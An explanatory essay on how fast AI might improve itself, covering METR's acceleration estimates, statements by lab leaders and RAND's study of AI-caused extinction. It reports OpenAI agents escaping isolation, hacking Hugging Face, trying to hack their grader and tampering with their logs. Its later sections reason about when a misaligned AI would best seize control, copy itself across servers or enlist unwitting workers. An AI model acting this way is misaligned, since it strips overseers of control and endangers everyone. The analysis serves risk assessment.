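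Anthropic reported that its engineers considered themselves four times as productive with Mythos. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this means Anthropic would be just as happy with no AI assistance if its technical staff could do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings, thinking and writing. The post considers a gain that large very unlikely. METR (2026) had similar doubts about a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its small sample and the coarseness and framing of its questions.

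Benzinga (2026) reports that by August, Anthropic had become less confident that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two, because its most concrete evaluations had begun to "saturate". A test saturates when models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer measure further improvement. METR warns of the same problem with the benchmarks behind its own estimate.

### Research without an answer key

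The best contrary evidence comes from ordinary research work. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and had people grade the results. None of the models met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor when they analysed a data centre.

On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and usually stuck with their first attempt. They also had trouble picking out the most important findings and preferred their own output to better work by people. An automated researcher would have to decide what to try next and notice when it had gone wrong, so these are serious weaknesses.

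The grades also show that benchmark scores can be a poor measure of such work. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index, the same kind of measure that METR used at Anthropic. When people graded their work against Epoch's standard, Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 was 17 points ahead. If two models with similar scores can differ that much in practice, research ability may not be growing twice as fast just because scores are.

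However, Epoch's result is compatible with METR's. Epoch tested whether AI could deliver finished work, whereas METR measured how fast a company improved its models with people still in charge. A model that doesn't meet the standard for an employee can still save a researcher days of work, as long as the researcher can correct its mistakes. Anthropic also has stronger models than the ones Epoch tested, and can judge many of its training experiments with a clear numerical score. Epoch's result is better evidence that companies still need people in the process than that METR's result is wrong.

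### What a doubling rules out

A doubling of progress counts against forecasts that AI would make little difference to AI research for years. It surprised even close observers. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Greenblatt's forecast could still be nearly right if the true figure is close to the bottom of METR's range.

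AI that roughly doubles the pace of progress has arrived before AI that multiplies it a hundredfold, much as Christiano predicted in 2018. This counts against a foom that begins while research is still going at human speed. A sudden jump could still come later, if AI crosses some threshold that today's models have not reached, and Yudkowsky and Soares's argument does not require one to have happened by now.

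Narayanan's position has held up better than the headline might suggest. He expects AI to make individuals much more productive while the remaining human work limits the whole process. A good example is a company whose staff feel twelve times as fast but whose models improve only twice as fast. If the staff are right, and some fixed part of the process can't go any faster, then under the bottleneck formula discussed earlier, that part must take up about 45% of the original time. Progress could then never be more than 2.2 times as fast as it was originally, so nearly all of the possible acceleration would already have happened.

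Cotra's model fits the same two numbers but gives a very different forecast. If staff became a hundred times as fast, progress would rise to about five and a half times its old pace, at least until ideas became harder to find. METR did not find an obvious bottleneck, which is some evidence for Cotra's model over the fixed limit, but a limit might become obvious only when Anthropic gets close to it.

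METR's figures also come from one company, so they can't show whether one project is pulling away from the rest, as a hard takeoff requires. A single year of data also can't distinguish an explosion from a temporary spurt. If Anthropic's pace stays at twice the old rate, its scores will rise over the next year by as much as they used to in two years. If the pace doubles again during that year, they will rise by as much as they used to in about 2.9 years. METR's confidence interval for the past year ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so another measurement of the same precision might not distinguish between these two cases.

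## What lab leaders say about takeoff speed

The people who run AI companies know more about takeoff speed than outsiders do, because they can see unreleased models, internal forecasts and the kind of evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report. They also stand to gain or lose enormous sums depending on what the public believes about AI, which gives them more reason to slant what they say.

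A lab leader who gives a date for superintelligence is predicting how *soon* AI will get there, which is compatible with a takeoff of any length. One who says AI will do a decade of research in a year is predicting how *fast* progress will be. Neither prediction implies that progress will be *abrupt*, with ability jumping above its earlier trend.

### Altman's changing expectations

In *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, a February 2023 essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that many people at the company thought it would be safest for AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that is generally smarter than people) to arrive soon and take off slowly. He argued that an early start would slow the takeoff because there would be less spare hardware for a new system to expand onto. A slow takeoff would give people more time to adapt and to learn from experience how to make AI safe.

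A year later, the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was trying to raise up to $7 trillion to build more AI chips. This was hard to reconcile with the essay, because more chips allow more experiments and more automated researchers. That speeds up a takeoff even if companies use the chips as soon as factories produce them, so that no hardware overhang builds up.

In September 2024, Sam Altman wrote that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days". Morris (2024) pointed out in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'* that 2,000 days is five and a half years and 5,000 is nearly fourteen, so the phrase covers anything from 2030 to 2038. It also doesn't specify what happens before then. In early 2025, Altman said he considered a fast takeoff more plausible than he had a couple of years earlier.

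In June 2025, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started". He called AI's help with AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and suggested that a decade's worth of research might be done in a year, or even a month. He still expected the experience to be "impressive but manageable", because progress would follow "one smooth curve".

A smooth takeoff is less comforting than Altman makes it sound. A decade of research in a month would be 120 times today's pace. Even if progress sped up smoothly to that rate, governments could have only weeks to deal with changes that would once have taken years. Altman argues that people will cope because they found new work after the Industrial Revolution, but that change took generations.

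By 2026 Altman sounded less relaxed. At Express Adda, an interview event in India, he said that the world was not prepared and that it was "going to be a faster takeoff than I originally thought", according to the blog post *Sam Altman*. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that comments by Altman and Elon Musk had renewed attention to "the singularity". That term is vague about speed. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who helped popularise it, predicted human-level AI in about 2029 and a merger of people and computers in about 2045, a transition of about 16 years.

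### Amodei's limits and his alarm

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the idea that a superior intelligence would transform the world in seconds or days, because progress needs more than intelligence. Cells and laboratory animals take time to grow however clever the experimenter is. Some questions lack data, and chaotic systems are hard for any mind to predict. Laws and habits slow the use of discoveries. He expected AI to find ways around many of these obstacles eventually, and to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten.

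Most of those limits apply to medicine more than to AI research, since a company can train and test a model without a clinical trial. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation autonomously. He could therefore come to expect self-improving AI sooner without contradicting what he had written about medicine.

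On 12 September 2026, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next AI. METR later also found that progress had sped up, but dated the faster pace from October 2025.

His other reason was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei worried that in six to twelve months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, shortened this to a warning that rogue swarms could take over the internet in as little as six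 months. But the essay makes this conditional on AI continuing to improve without the necessary safeguards, and the damage it describes is far short of human extinction.

Amodei also told CBS News (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, 2026) that AI's "exponential" growth was a "warning sign". In the growth models, exponential growth is not an acceleration, because the growth rate stays constant. In his essay, Amodei makes the stronger claim that the growth rate has risen.

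### The odds that Clark gave

In his newsletter, Jack Clark put the chance of a frontier model training its successor without human involvement at 30% by the end of 2027 and more than 60% by the end of 2028. He did not expect it in 2026. This event would not necessarily be an intelligence explosion, since the successor might be only slightly better than its parent or take many months to train. Clark gave no odds for what would follow, though he told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that "if anything, the speed will accelerate further".

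Clark didn't give a higher figure for 2027 mainly because he saw few signs that AI could produce original ideas, though he thought it could already do most of the methodical engineering that advances the field. He found it mildly discouraging that the standard example of AI creativity was still "Move 37", a Go move that AlphaGo played in 2016. Since he wrote this in May, AI systems have produced major new mathematics, which provides some of the evidence he was missing. However, he had also warned that mathematics might be unusually well suited to AI.

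In June, Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro described three possible futures in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, without giving odds for any of them:

- **A stall.** Progress levels off, because research judgement doesn't improve with scale or because chips and energy run short. Favaro and Clark thought this unlikely.
- **Compounding gains with people in charge.** AI does most of the work while people choose directions and judge results. They thought the evidence pointed here.
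- **Full recursive self-improvement.** AI builds its own successors, and the supply of compute largely sets the pace.

Even in the third future, they did not expect factories, markets or societies to change at once, since more intelligence "can't hold elections sooner than a constitution dictates". The takeoff they described could be fast inside the laboratory but slow outside it. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported that critics were not convinced such a takeoff was near.

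### OpenAI's chief scientist

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave a similar warning in *An Alien Mind* (6 September 2026). Based on internal results, he strongly expected that progress could continue at its present speed until AI was improving itself recursively. He thought that over the next few years AI systems would probably bring further leaps at least as large as recent ones and increasingly drive their own development.

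Pachocki is describing progress sustained at its present speed, which would not be an acceleration. His "capability jumps" are the differences between successive systems, which can be large even when they follow the existing trend. He also thinks that progress over several years comes mainly from using larger computers, and that new algorithms tend to follow access to compute. If he is right about that, it would be harder for software alone to produce an explosion.

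He concluded that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". But he also wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier.

### Hassabis, Musk and Zuckerberg

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told the Guardian in August 2025 that AI's effects might be ten times as large as the Industrial Revolution's and arrive perhaps ten times as fast. That would be roughly a decade, if the Industrial Revolution took about a century. Clark considers DeepMind the most cautious of the three leading labs about automating its own research, because it speaks of automating alignment research "when feasible".

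Elon Musk has mostly given dates. In March 2024 he predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human within the following year, and smarter than all humans combined by 2029. Those dates imply a takeoff of about four years, though he did not explicitly forecast its length.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in a July 2025 letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, that his company had begun to see its AI systems improve themselves. He called the improvement slow for now but undeniable, and said superintelligence was in sight.

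In September 2026, Musk, Hassabis and Altman supported Amodei's call for a slower pace, according to *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026). Their agreement shows that they found the present pace worrying, but we can't infer from it how long any of them expects a takeoff to last.

| Date | Speaker | Claim | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Altman | AGI soon, followed by a slow takeoff, would be safest | How soon and how fast, as a preference |
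| March 2024 | Musk | AI smarter than any one person by the end of 2025 | How soon |
| September 2024 | Altman | Superintelligence possible in a few thousand days | How soon |
| October 2024 | Amodei | 50 to 100 years of biology in five to ten | How fast |
| Early 2025 | Altman | A fast takeoff is more plausible than before | How fast |
| June 2025 | Altman | Takeoff has started and will follow a smooth curve | How soon and how abruptly |
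| July 2025 | Zuckerberg | AI is improving itself, slowly for now | How fast |
| August 2025 | Hassabis | Perhaps ten times as fast as the Industrial Revolution | How fast |
| January 2026 | Amodei | AI may build its successor within one or two years | How soon |
| Early 2026 | Altman | Takeoff will be faster than he originally thought | How fast |
| May 2026 | Clark | More than 60% chance of self-built successors by the end of 2028 | How soon |
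| September 2026 | Pachocki | The present speed could last into recursive self-improvement | How fast |
| September 2026 | Amodei | Progress has been drastically faster since the summer | How fast |

Altman and Amodei have both become more worried about speed since 2024. But none of the lab leaders cited here predicts a foom, in which one system leaps ahead within hours or days, and the only one who directly addresses abruptness denies that there will be a jump. Their views are much closer to Christiano's than to Yudkowsky's 2013 account, so citing them in support of that account stretches what they said.

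### A threshold in a share prospectus

In early November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in the securities filing for its stock market launch that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra, this threshold, which is part of Anthropic's safety policy, has two conditions. Capabilities must be improving, or be about to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research. It must also be plausible that automation caused the speedup, rather than extra compute or other inputs.

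Cotra reads METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, but it is a close call. METR estimated a factor of about 2 overall, but only about 1.7 from AI alone. Whether that is enough depends on how strictly one reads the second condition.

Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, which discourages exaggeration, but they can also sue over an undisclosed risk, which encourages companies to list anything that might happen. The phrase "may imminently" also commits Anthropic to very little. The filing is still better evidence than a podcast interview because it uses a defined threshold that outsiders can compare with METR's figures.

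### Fear as advertising

Tangermann argues in *Anthropic CEO Warns That the AI Tech He's Creating Could Ravage Human Civilization* that AI leaders gain by frightening investors, because a technology that could devastate humanity must be very powerful. The timing of some warnings fits this argument. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic published its June warning, and its call for the industry to be ready to pause, as it was preparing to sell shares. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya instead accused Amodei of using his September essay to try to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Musk's endorsement also came from someone with a business interest, since he rents data centre capacity to Anthropic.

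A sales motive explains predictions of superintelligence fairly well, but it is a poor explanation for some of the lab leaders' admissions. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's main method for catching misbehaviour, reading a model's written reasoning, was becoming less reliable. Customers might pay more for an AI that can do a researcher's job, but they are unlikely to pay more for one whose maker doubts that it can be monitored.

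Slowing development costs a lab money, so it is more convincing than an essay. Berkowitz reports that in August 2026 OpenAI said it would slow development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns. On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic was delaying its own next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve future ones.

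These promises seem to have required little sacrifice. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, and that Amodei wanted the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, several times longer than his company's 14. The mathematician Olle Häggström imagined that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of full self-improvement from a dangerous level of ability, in which case the waiting periods would add only 12 weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the offer so inadequate that it left him almost speechless. The promise is weak evidence that Amodei believes his own warning, since an executive who thought the danger exaggerated could have made the same promise just as easily.

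### Warning while racing

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released an open statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also pointed to Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. By 24 November, more than 1,000 people had signed, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster.

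Favaro and Clark defend Anthropic's choice not to stop alone by arguing that a pause by one company would change who was in front without slowing the rest. They said they expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if its rivals verifiably did the same. Amodei adds that a leading company can pull others towards better safety practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that being in the lead also prompts rivals to race, and that by Amodei's own account a company can raise standards from second place.

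This dispute is more about Anthropic's conduct than about takeoff speed. A company can behave badly and still be right about how fast AI is improving. The racing is evidence against the most extreme reading of the warnings, because executives who were certain that catastrophe was imminent would probably stop. It is easier to reconcile with a belief that the risk is moderate and that rivals would run a larger one.

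Employees have somewhat different incentives. Jacob Coxon, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). Over 1,000 AI workers also petitioned the American government for regulation. On 24 November, Axios reported that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought their companies could safely release their strongest models. These models were far more powerful than the public ones, and both companies had found them hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought they could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop.

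The Axios report is evidence about how dangerous the models are and how far the internal ones are ahead of the public ones, but not about how quickly they are improving. The gap still matters, because if the companies keep their best models to themselves, as some staff were proposing, the public might not see a takeoff until much of it had happened. Fearful employees may also be unrepresentative, since safety-minded companies attract people who worry about AI, and reporters are more likely to quote those people.

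### Earlier predictions

Lab leaders have usually been right about the direction of AI progress but have often expected it too soon. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, describes Amodei's record as mixed. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and essentially all of it within a year. At Anthropic, Claude's share of merged code passed 90% only in September 2026, about a year after the six-month mark. The company's leaders had claimed 90% sooner by including scripts and experimental code, so the accuracy of the prediction depends partly on which code is counted.

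Musk's prediction for 2025 failed, since AI still couldn't match Epoch AI's staff at their own work nearly a year after the deadline. Altman's prediction for 2026 was more accurate. He wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that the year would probably bring systems that can "figure out novel insights", and AI's results in mathematics that year support this. It is too early to judge his prediction that robots may do real-world tasks in 2027.

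Amodei also wrote in 2024 that "powerful AI", better than a Nobel laureate in most fields, could come as early as 2026. This has come only partly true, since AI now surpasses leading mathematicians on some problems but still lags behind people at ordinary research. The forecast is hard to prove wrong, because he gave 2026 as the earliest possible date and said it might take much longer.

Nearly all of these predictions are about when AI would reach some ability. Predictions about how fast AI would improve after automating its own research can't be checked yet, because no company has fully automated AI research. The lab leaders' record on dates is not especially good, and even a good record would be only modest evidence about takeoff speed.

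### What other researchers expect

AI researchers as a group have been more doubtful of a fast takeoff than the executives. In a 2016 survey, Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all tasks within two years of that point. The middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 25%. When AI Impacts repeated the question in 2022, the median was again 10% for two years, and it was 60% for thirty years.

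These surveys came before AI did much AI research, and their respondents have sharply revised other forecasts. In 2022 they gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by about 2060, but in 2023 they moved that date to 2047. The two years in the question also begin only once machines outperform people at everything. A company could automate AI research well before then, so someone could expect an intelligence explosion and still answer 10%.

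*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. They disagreed about what would happen after AI became an autonomous developer, and those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies.

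Company researchers may be less sceptical because they have seen more. They may also have joined because they already believed in fast progress, or have come to share their colleagues' views. METR's assessment partly tests these explanations, because it gave outsiders access to inside evidence. Most of that team came to believe in an acceleration they had not expected, which supports the insiders' view of how fast AI is improving now. METR remained unsure whether the acceleration would continue.

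## Whether one AI system could end the world suddenly

An intelligence explosion would leave some company with extraordinarily capable AI in its data centres. For the world to end suddenly, that AI would also have to be misaligned, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, and so far ahead that nobody could stop it. It would then need a way to kill people. There is even less direct evidence about these steps than about self-improvement, because researchers can measure how fast AI research is going, but nobody has observed an AI trying to overpower a country.

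### When a lead becomes decisive

On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra describes a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to impose your will on everyone else. A company, a government or an AI pursuing its own goals could have one. The leading AI companies are only months apart, which seems far too close for any of them to have such an advantage.

An acceleration could turn a short lead into a long one. Suppose company A is three months ahead of company B, and AI research speeds up tenfold once a company's models reach a certain level. A reaches that level on 1 January and B reaches it on 1 April. In between, A works for three months at ten times the old pace:

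$$3 \text{ months} \times 10 = 30 \text{ months of progress at the old pace}$$

A's lead has grown from three months' to 30 months' worth of work at the original speed, although B never slowed down. From April both companies work ten times as fast, so B reaches A's April position in July, but by then A has done another 30 months' worth. With a twofold speed-up, which METR estimated at Anthropic, A's lead would grow only to six months' worth.

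William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that when growth is faster than exponential, a small lead becomes proportionally larger even if everyone follows the same path. In the growth equation from earlier with *p* = 2, ability is inversely proportional to the time left before the vertical asymptote. If A has 12 months left and B has 15, A is 1.25 times as capable as B. Eleven months later, A has one month left and B has four, so A is four times as capable. Real growth would leave this curve at some point, but the lead could become very large before then.

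Whether a lead in AI would be decisive depends on how large a lead it gives in physical technology. Cotra thinks a six-month lead in AI probably would be decisive if it meant a lead of centuries in weapons technology. This could happen if superhuman AI needed only months or weeks to develop physical technologies that would have taken people centuries. If AI first had to automate factories and laboratories, physical technology would advance more gradually, and a six-month lead would give a much smaller advantage.

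*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives a more modest figure. If output doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start produces four times as much as its rival. That is a huge military advantage, but it may not be decisive against a country with nuclear weapons. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 but did not subdue the Soviet Union. A lead would matter more if it included an effective missile defence, because the leader could then attack without fear of retaliation. Chan and colleagues give cyberspace as another area where an intelligence explosion could make a modest lead decisive.

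### How far behind the others are

Several groups are close behind the leaders. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had been about four months behind the best closed models since January. That estimate counts an open model as caught up once the closed model is no longer clearly better. If the open model has to score higher, the lag is six months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months.

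These lags would matter more if research sped up for whoever reached the threshold first. With a tenfold speedup, four months would bring as much progress as 40 months at today's pace, and seven months would bring almost six years' worth. The true lags are also probably longer. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on tests with private questions, and that companies do not always release their best models. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, an open model four months behind the public frontier is seven months behind the company's best model.

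Leaks could shorten the lead. A better training method may consist of a few ideas that an employee can take to another company, and a model is a set of files that a spy can copy. In the example above, if B stole A's method a month after A's breakthrough and could use it immediately, A's lead would be 10 months of old-pace progress instead of 30. But a stolen copy of a misaligned model is also misaligned, so theft could keep the companies level with each other without helping people control any of their systems.

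A rival with more chips might also catch up. In the simple model that Cotra used to interpret METR's figures, quadrupling the compute for experiments doubles the speed of research if the amount of research labour stays the same. A company that is first to a new idea may therefore lose its lead to a company that copies the idea and has more chips. If the leader also has the most chips, its extra compute will widen the gap instead.

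Governments could also intervene by ordering a company to stop, taking over its data centres or cutting off their electricity. They can act quickly when alarmed. Binder reports that the American government temporarily placed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release because of its hacking abilities. But Anthropic had announced that model publicly, and a breakthrough inside a company might stay secret for months. Foreign governments could also try to stop a runaway leader, which would be dangerous. Chan and colleagues warn that states could take or threaten pre-emptive action if they expected a rival to gain a decisive lead.

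An AI that turned against its makers would start from a weaker position than the company that built it. The chips, electricity and money belong to other people, so its superior ability is of little use until it can direct some of those resources without anyone stopping it. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows how this might begin. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI had set about 1,200 agents to work in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. So "one AI system" could mean thousands of copies working together. But people found out what these agents had done, and hacking one company is far from overcoming everyone else.

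### What RAND found

The best-known study of whether AI could physically kill everyone comes from RAND, an American research organisation famous for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, described the study in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American in 2025. His team started with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. The team examined whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try, and counted only the death of every human being as extinction.

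RAND studied three ways AI might cause human extinction. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study's conclusion on each.

| Route | Main obstacle | RAND's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | People are too numerous and too spread out, even if all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads exploded | No plausible way to cause extinction |
| Engineered diseases | Some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them | Unable to say whether extinction is likely, but unable to rule it out |
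| Deliberate heating of the planet | Somebody would have to make enormous quantities of powerful greenhouse gases without anyone noticing | A true extinction threat, though it is unclear how AI would help bring it about |

Causing human extinction is much harder than causing a catastrophe. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer writes that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

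On any of these routes, the team concluded, an AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing human extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and do not find out what it is doing;
- the ability to keep running once there is nobody left to maintain it.

If any of the four abilities were missing, the attempt would fail. Vermeer called extinction by AI immensely challenging but "not absurd", and thought somebody might build a system with all four, perhaps by accident. He did not think this justified halting AI development, because people would lose benefits they care about to avoid a very uncertain disaster.

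The study is good evidence that a clever enough computer program could not simply decide to kill everyone and succeed within a week. It is weaker evidence about what a superintelligence could do, because the researchers mostly considered each known danger separately. The Sociable quotes them as acknowledging that a capable enemy might combine several methods, and that a much smaller population would be far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe. A superintelligence might also use technology that nobody has invented yet, which no study can assess.

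Under RAND's definition, a disaster that left 800,000 people alive would not count as extinction, but most people would call it the end of the world.

### Experiments and factories

New technology could remove some of the obstacles that RAND found, so whether an AI could end the world suddenly depends heavily on how fast it could develop that technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe two accelerations that might follow an intelligence explosion. In a *technology explosion*, AIs that do research greatly speed up science and engineering. In an *industrial explosion*, robots and automated factories build more robots and factories, so industry grows much faster than it could with a limited number of human workers.

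*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that research effort would have to rise at least 600-fold over ten years to produce a century's worth of technological progress in that time. Because scientists also need equipment and have to wait for experiments to finish, MacAskill and Moorhouse round the requirement up to 1,000-fold and then multiply it by ten. In their conservative scenario, research effort grows about ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers, a thousand times more than the 10,000-fold they require.

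The factor of ten is assumed rather than measured, so that margin is less certain than it looks. The argument is also about the average pace of technology. Faster progress in fields such as mathematics could raise that average even if medicine stood still. But an AI trying to build one particular weapon would have to wait for any slow series of biological experiments the weapon requires, however much mathematics it discovers in the meantime.

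Industry would probably speed up later than research. Binder estimated the possible pace from American government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. A fully automated economy using the production methods of 2017 could double its output about once a year, or in well under two years counting construction time. It could grow this fast because it could manufacture its own workers, while today's economy would have nobody to work in the extra factories.

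But the world doesn't yet have an automated economy. Binder calculates that if AI that could do all human intellectual work arrived today, total production would still take several years to double. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and about two more to double again. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect a gradual start, because people would have to help build the first capable robots. They think output could eventually double every few months, or faster still, since some living things copy themselves within days.

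Epoch AI finds that robot production doubles about every three years on average and can't grow much faster until new factories open. A shortage of precision gears limits production of humanoid robots to roughly 500,000 a year, about 30 times current output, though Epoch AI expects the limit to rise. In Binder's scenario, robot production reaches tens of millions of units within a few years. Manufacturers could reach that figure only by building a much larger supply chain, which would be very hard to do without attracting attention.

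These delays are a serious objection to the claim that an AI could cause a catastrophe within days of becoming superhuman. They are a weaker objection if the catastrophe takes a year or two, and they might not apply at all if the AI needed only equipment that already exists.

### What an AI could use that already exists

People who expect a fast physical takeoff reply that a superhuman planner would need fewer experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that when thinking is abundant and experiments are scarce, it's worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human research to choosing the right experiment and analysing the result. AI could also learn more from old data, and in some fields it could use simulations instead of physical tests.

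An AI would not have to build its own laboratories, because many existing laboratories and factories take orders from customers. If it had money, it could also hire people who didn't know who they were working for. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to manage human workers in the early stages of automation. A misaligned AI in that position could have people working for it all over the world before there were many robots. RAND has warned that once robots are common, millions of them might be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI.

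Attackers may also have less physical work to do than defenders. Chan and colleagues observe that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each patient. Countries can reduce this disadvantage in advance by stockpiling protective equipment, cleaning the air in buildings and monitoring for new diseases, none of which depends on designing a vaccine in time.

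Better planning could save an AI time by replacing many experiments with predictable results. The AI would still need to run experiments whose results nobody could predict, and biology and human behaviour are often unpredictable. It would also face a version of the problem that Yudkowsky describes for engineers, because it could test parts of a plan to overpower humanity but could never rehearse the whole plan. Since a failed attempt would alert everyone, a cautious AI might prepare for months or years, even if it could think of a plan in an afternoon.

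Those preparations could happen during the secret phase of Bostrom's takeover scenario. Physical delays would then give people warning only if someone was watching the right laboratories, factories and data centres.

### Why an AI might wait

An AI that killed everyone tomorrow would soon stop working, because people run the power stations, repair the cooling systems and make the chips. The Sociable quotes RAND's conclusion that if a pandemic killed enough people, the infrastructure that AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down". A misaligned AI that had goals to pursue afterwards would have a strong reason to keep people alive until machines could do their work.

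An AI planning to do without people would need to replace nearly all human labor, which is harder than achieving rapid growth. Binder argues that an economy could grow 20-fold even if people still had to do one task in twenty, because the workers freed from the other nineteen could move to that one. But the AI would still depend on people for that task. For example, if no robot could repair a certain kind of electrical transformer, the AI would still need a person who could.

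However, an AI would not have to replace the whole economy, because it has no use for farms, schools or hospitals. A few data centres with their own power supply and a stock of spare parts might keep it going while it built more. It could also keep some people alive and working. In the most extreme version of a fast takeoff that Cotra describes, AI systems quickly invent microscopic computers that copy themselves, and then need no people. That would remove the reason to wait, but it requires a technology explosion fast enough to overcome most of the delays described above.

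An AI might also have reasons to hurry. Its makers could discover its real goals and retrain it, or replace it with a newer model. Another company might build a stronger AI with different goals. If that company is only three months behind, a misaligned AI may not be the most capable system in the world for long.

Suppose an AI would have a 30% chance of seizing control today and a 90% chance if it waited a year. If there is a 50% chance that people retrain it or a rival overtakes it during that year, waiting gives it

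$$0.5 \times 0.9 = 45\%$$

and it does better to wait. If the chance of being caught or overtaken is 80%, waiting gives it only 18%, and it does better to act immediately. In that case it would fail seven times out of ten, and each failure would give people the clear warning that Yudkowsky and Soares doubt they will get. A world with many competing AI projects might therefore see clumsy takeover attempts before it saw a competent one.

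This calculation is about seizing control, which an AI can do while it still depends on people. Competition gives it a reason to take control early, but it also has a reason to put off killing anyone whose work it needs. It could therefore take power quickly and leave most people alive for years.

### Losing control and dying

Mowshowitz distinguishes three events: the point of no return, when human decisions stop mattering; a visible takeover, when AI systems are clearly in charge; and the death of every person. They could be years apart, and each could be sudden or slow.

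The point of no return could come very suddenly. For example, a misaligned AI might copy itself overnight onto thousands of servers in different countries. If nobody could find and switch off all the copies, and the copies were capable enough to win any later contest, people would have lost control of the future by morning. Nobody would have died, daily life would continue as usual, and it might be a long time before anyone knew that something had happened.

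An AI takeover could also come gradually, through the slow loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux warns that there might be no "clear, dramatic moment" when people lose their ability to set and pursue their own goals. The change might even feel convenient, as decisions seemed to get easier, until AI had shaped every option people had.

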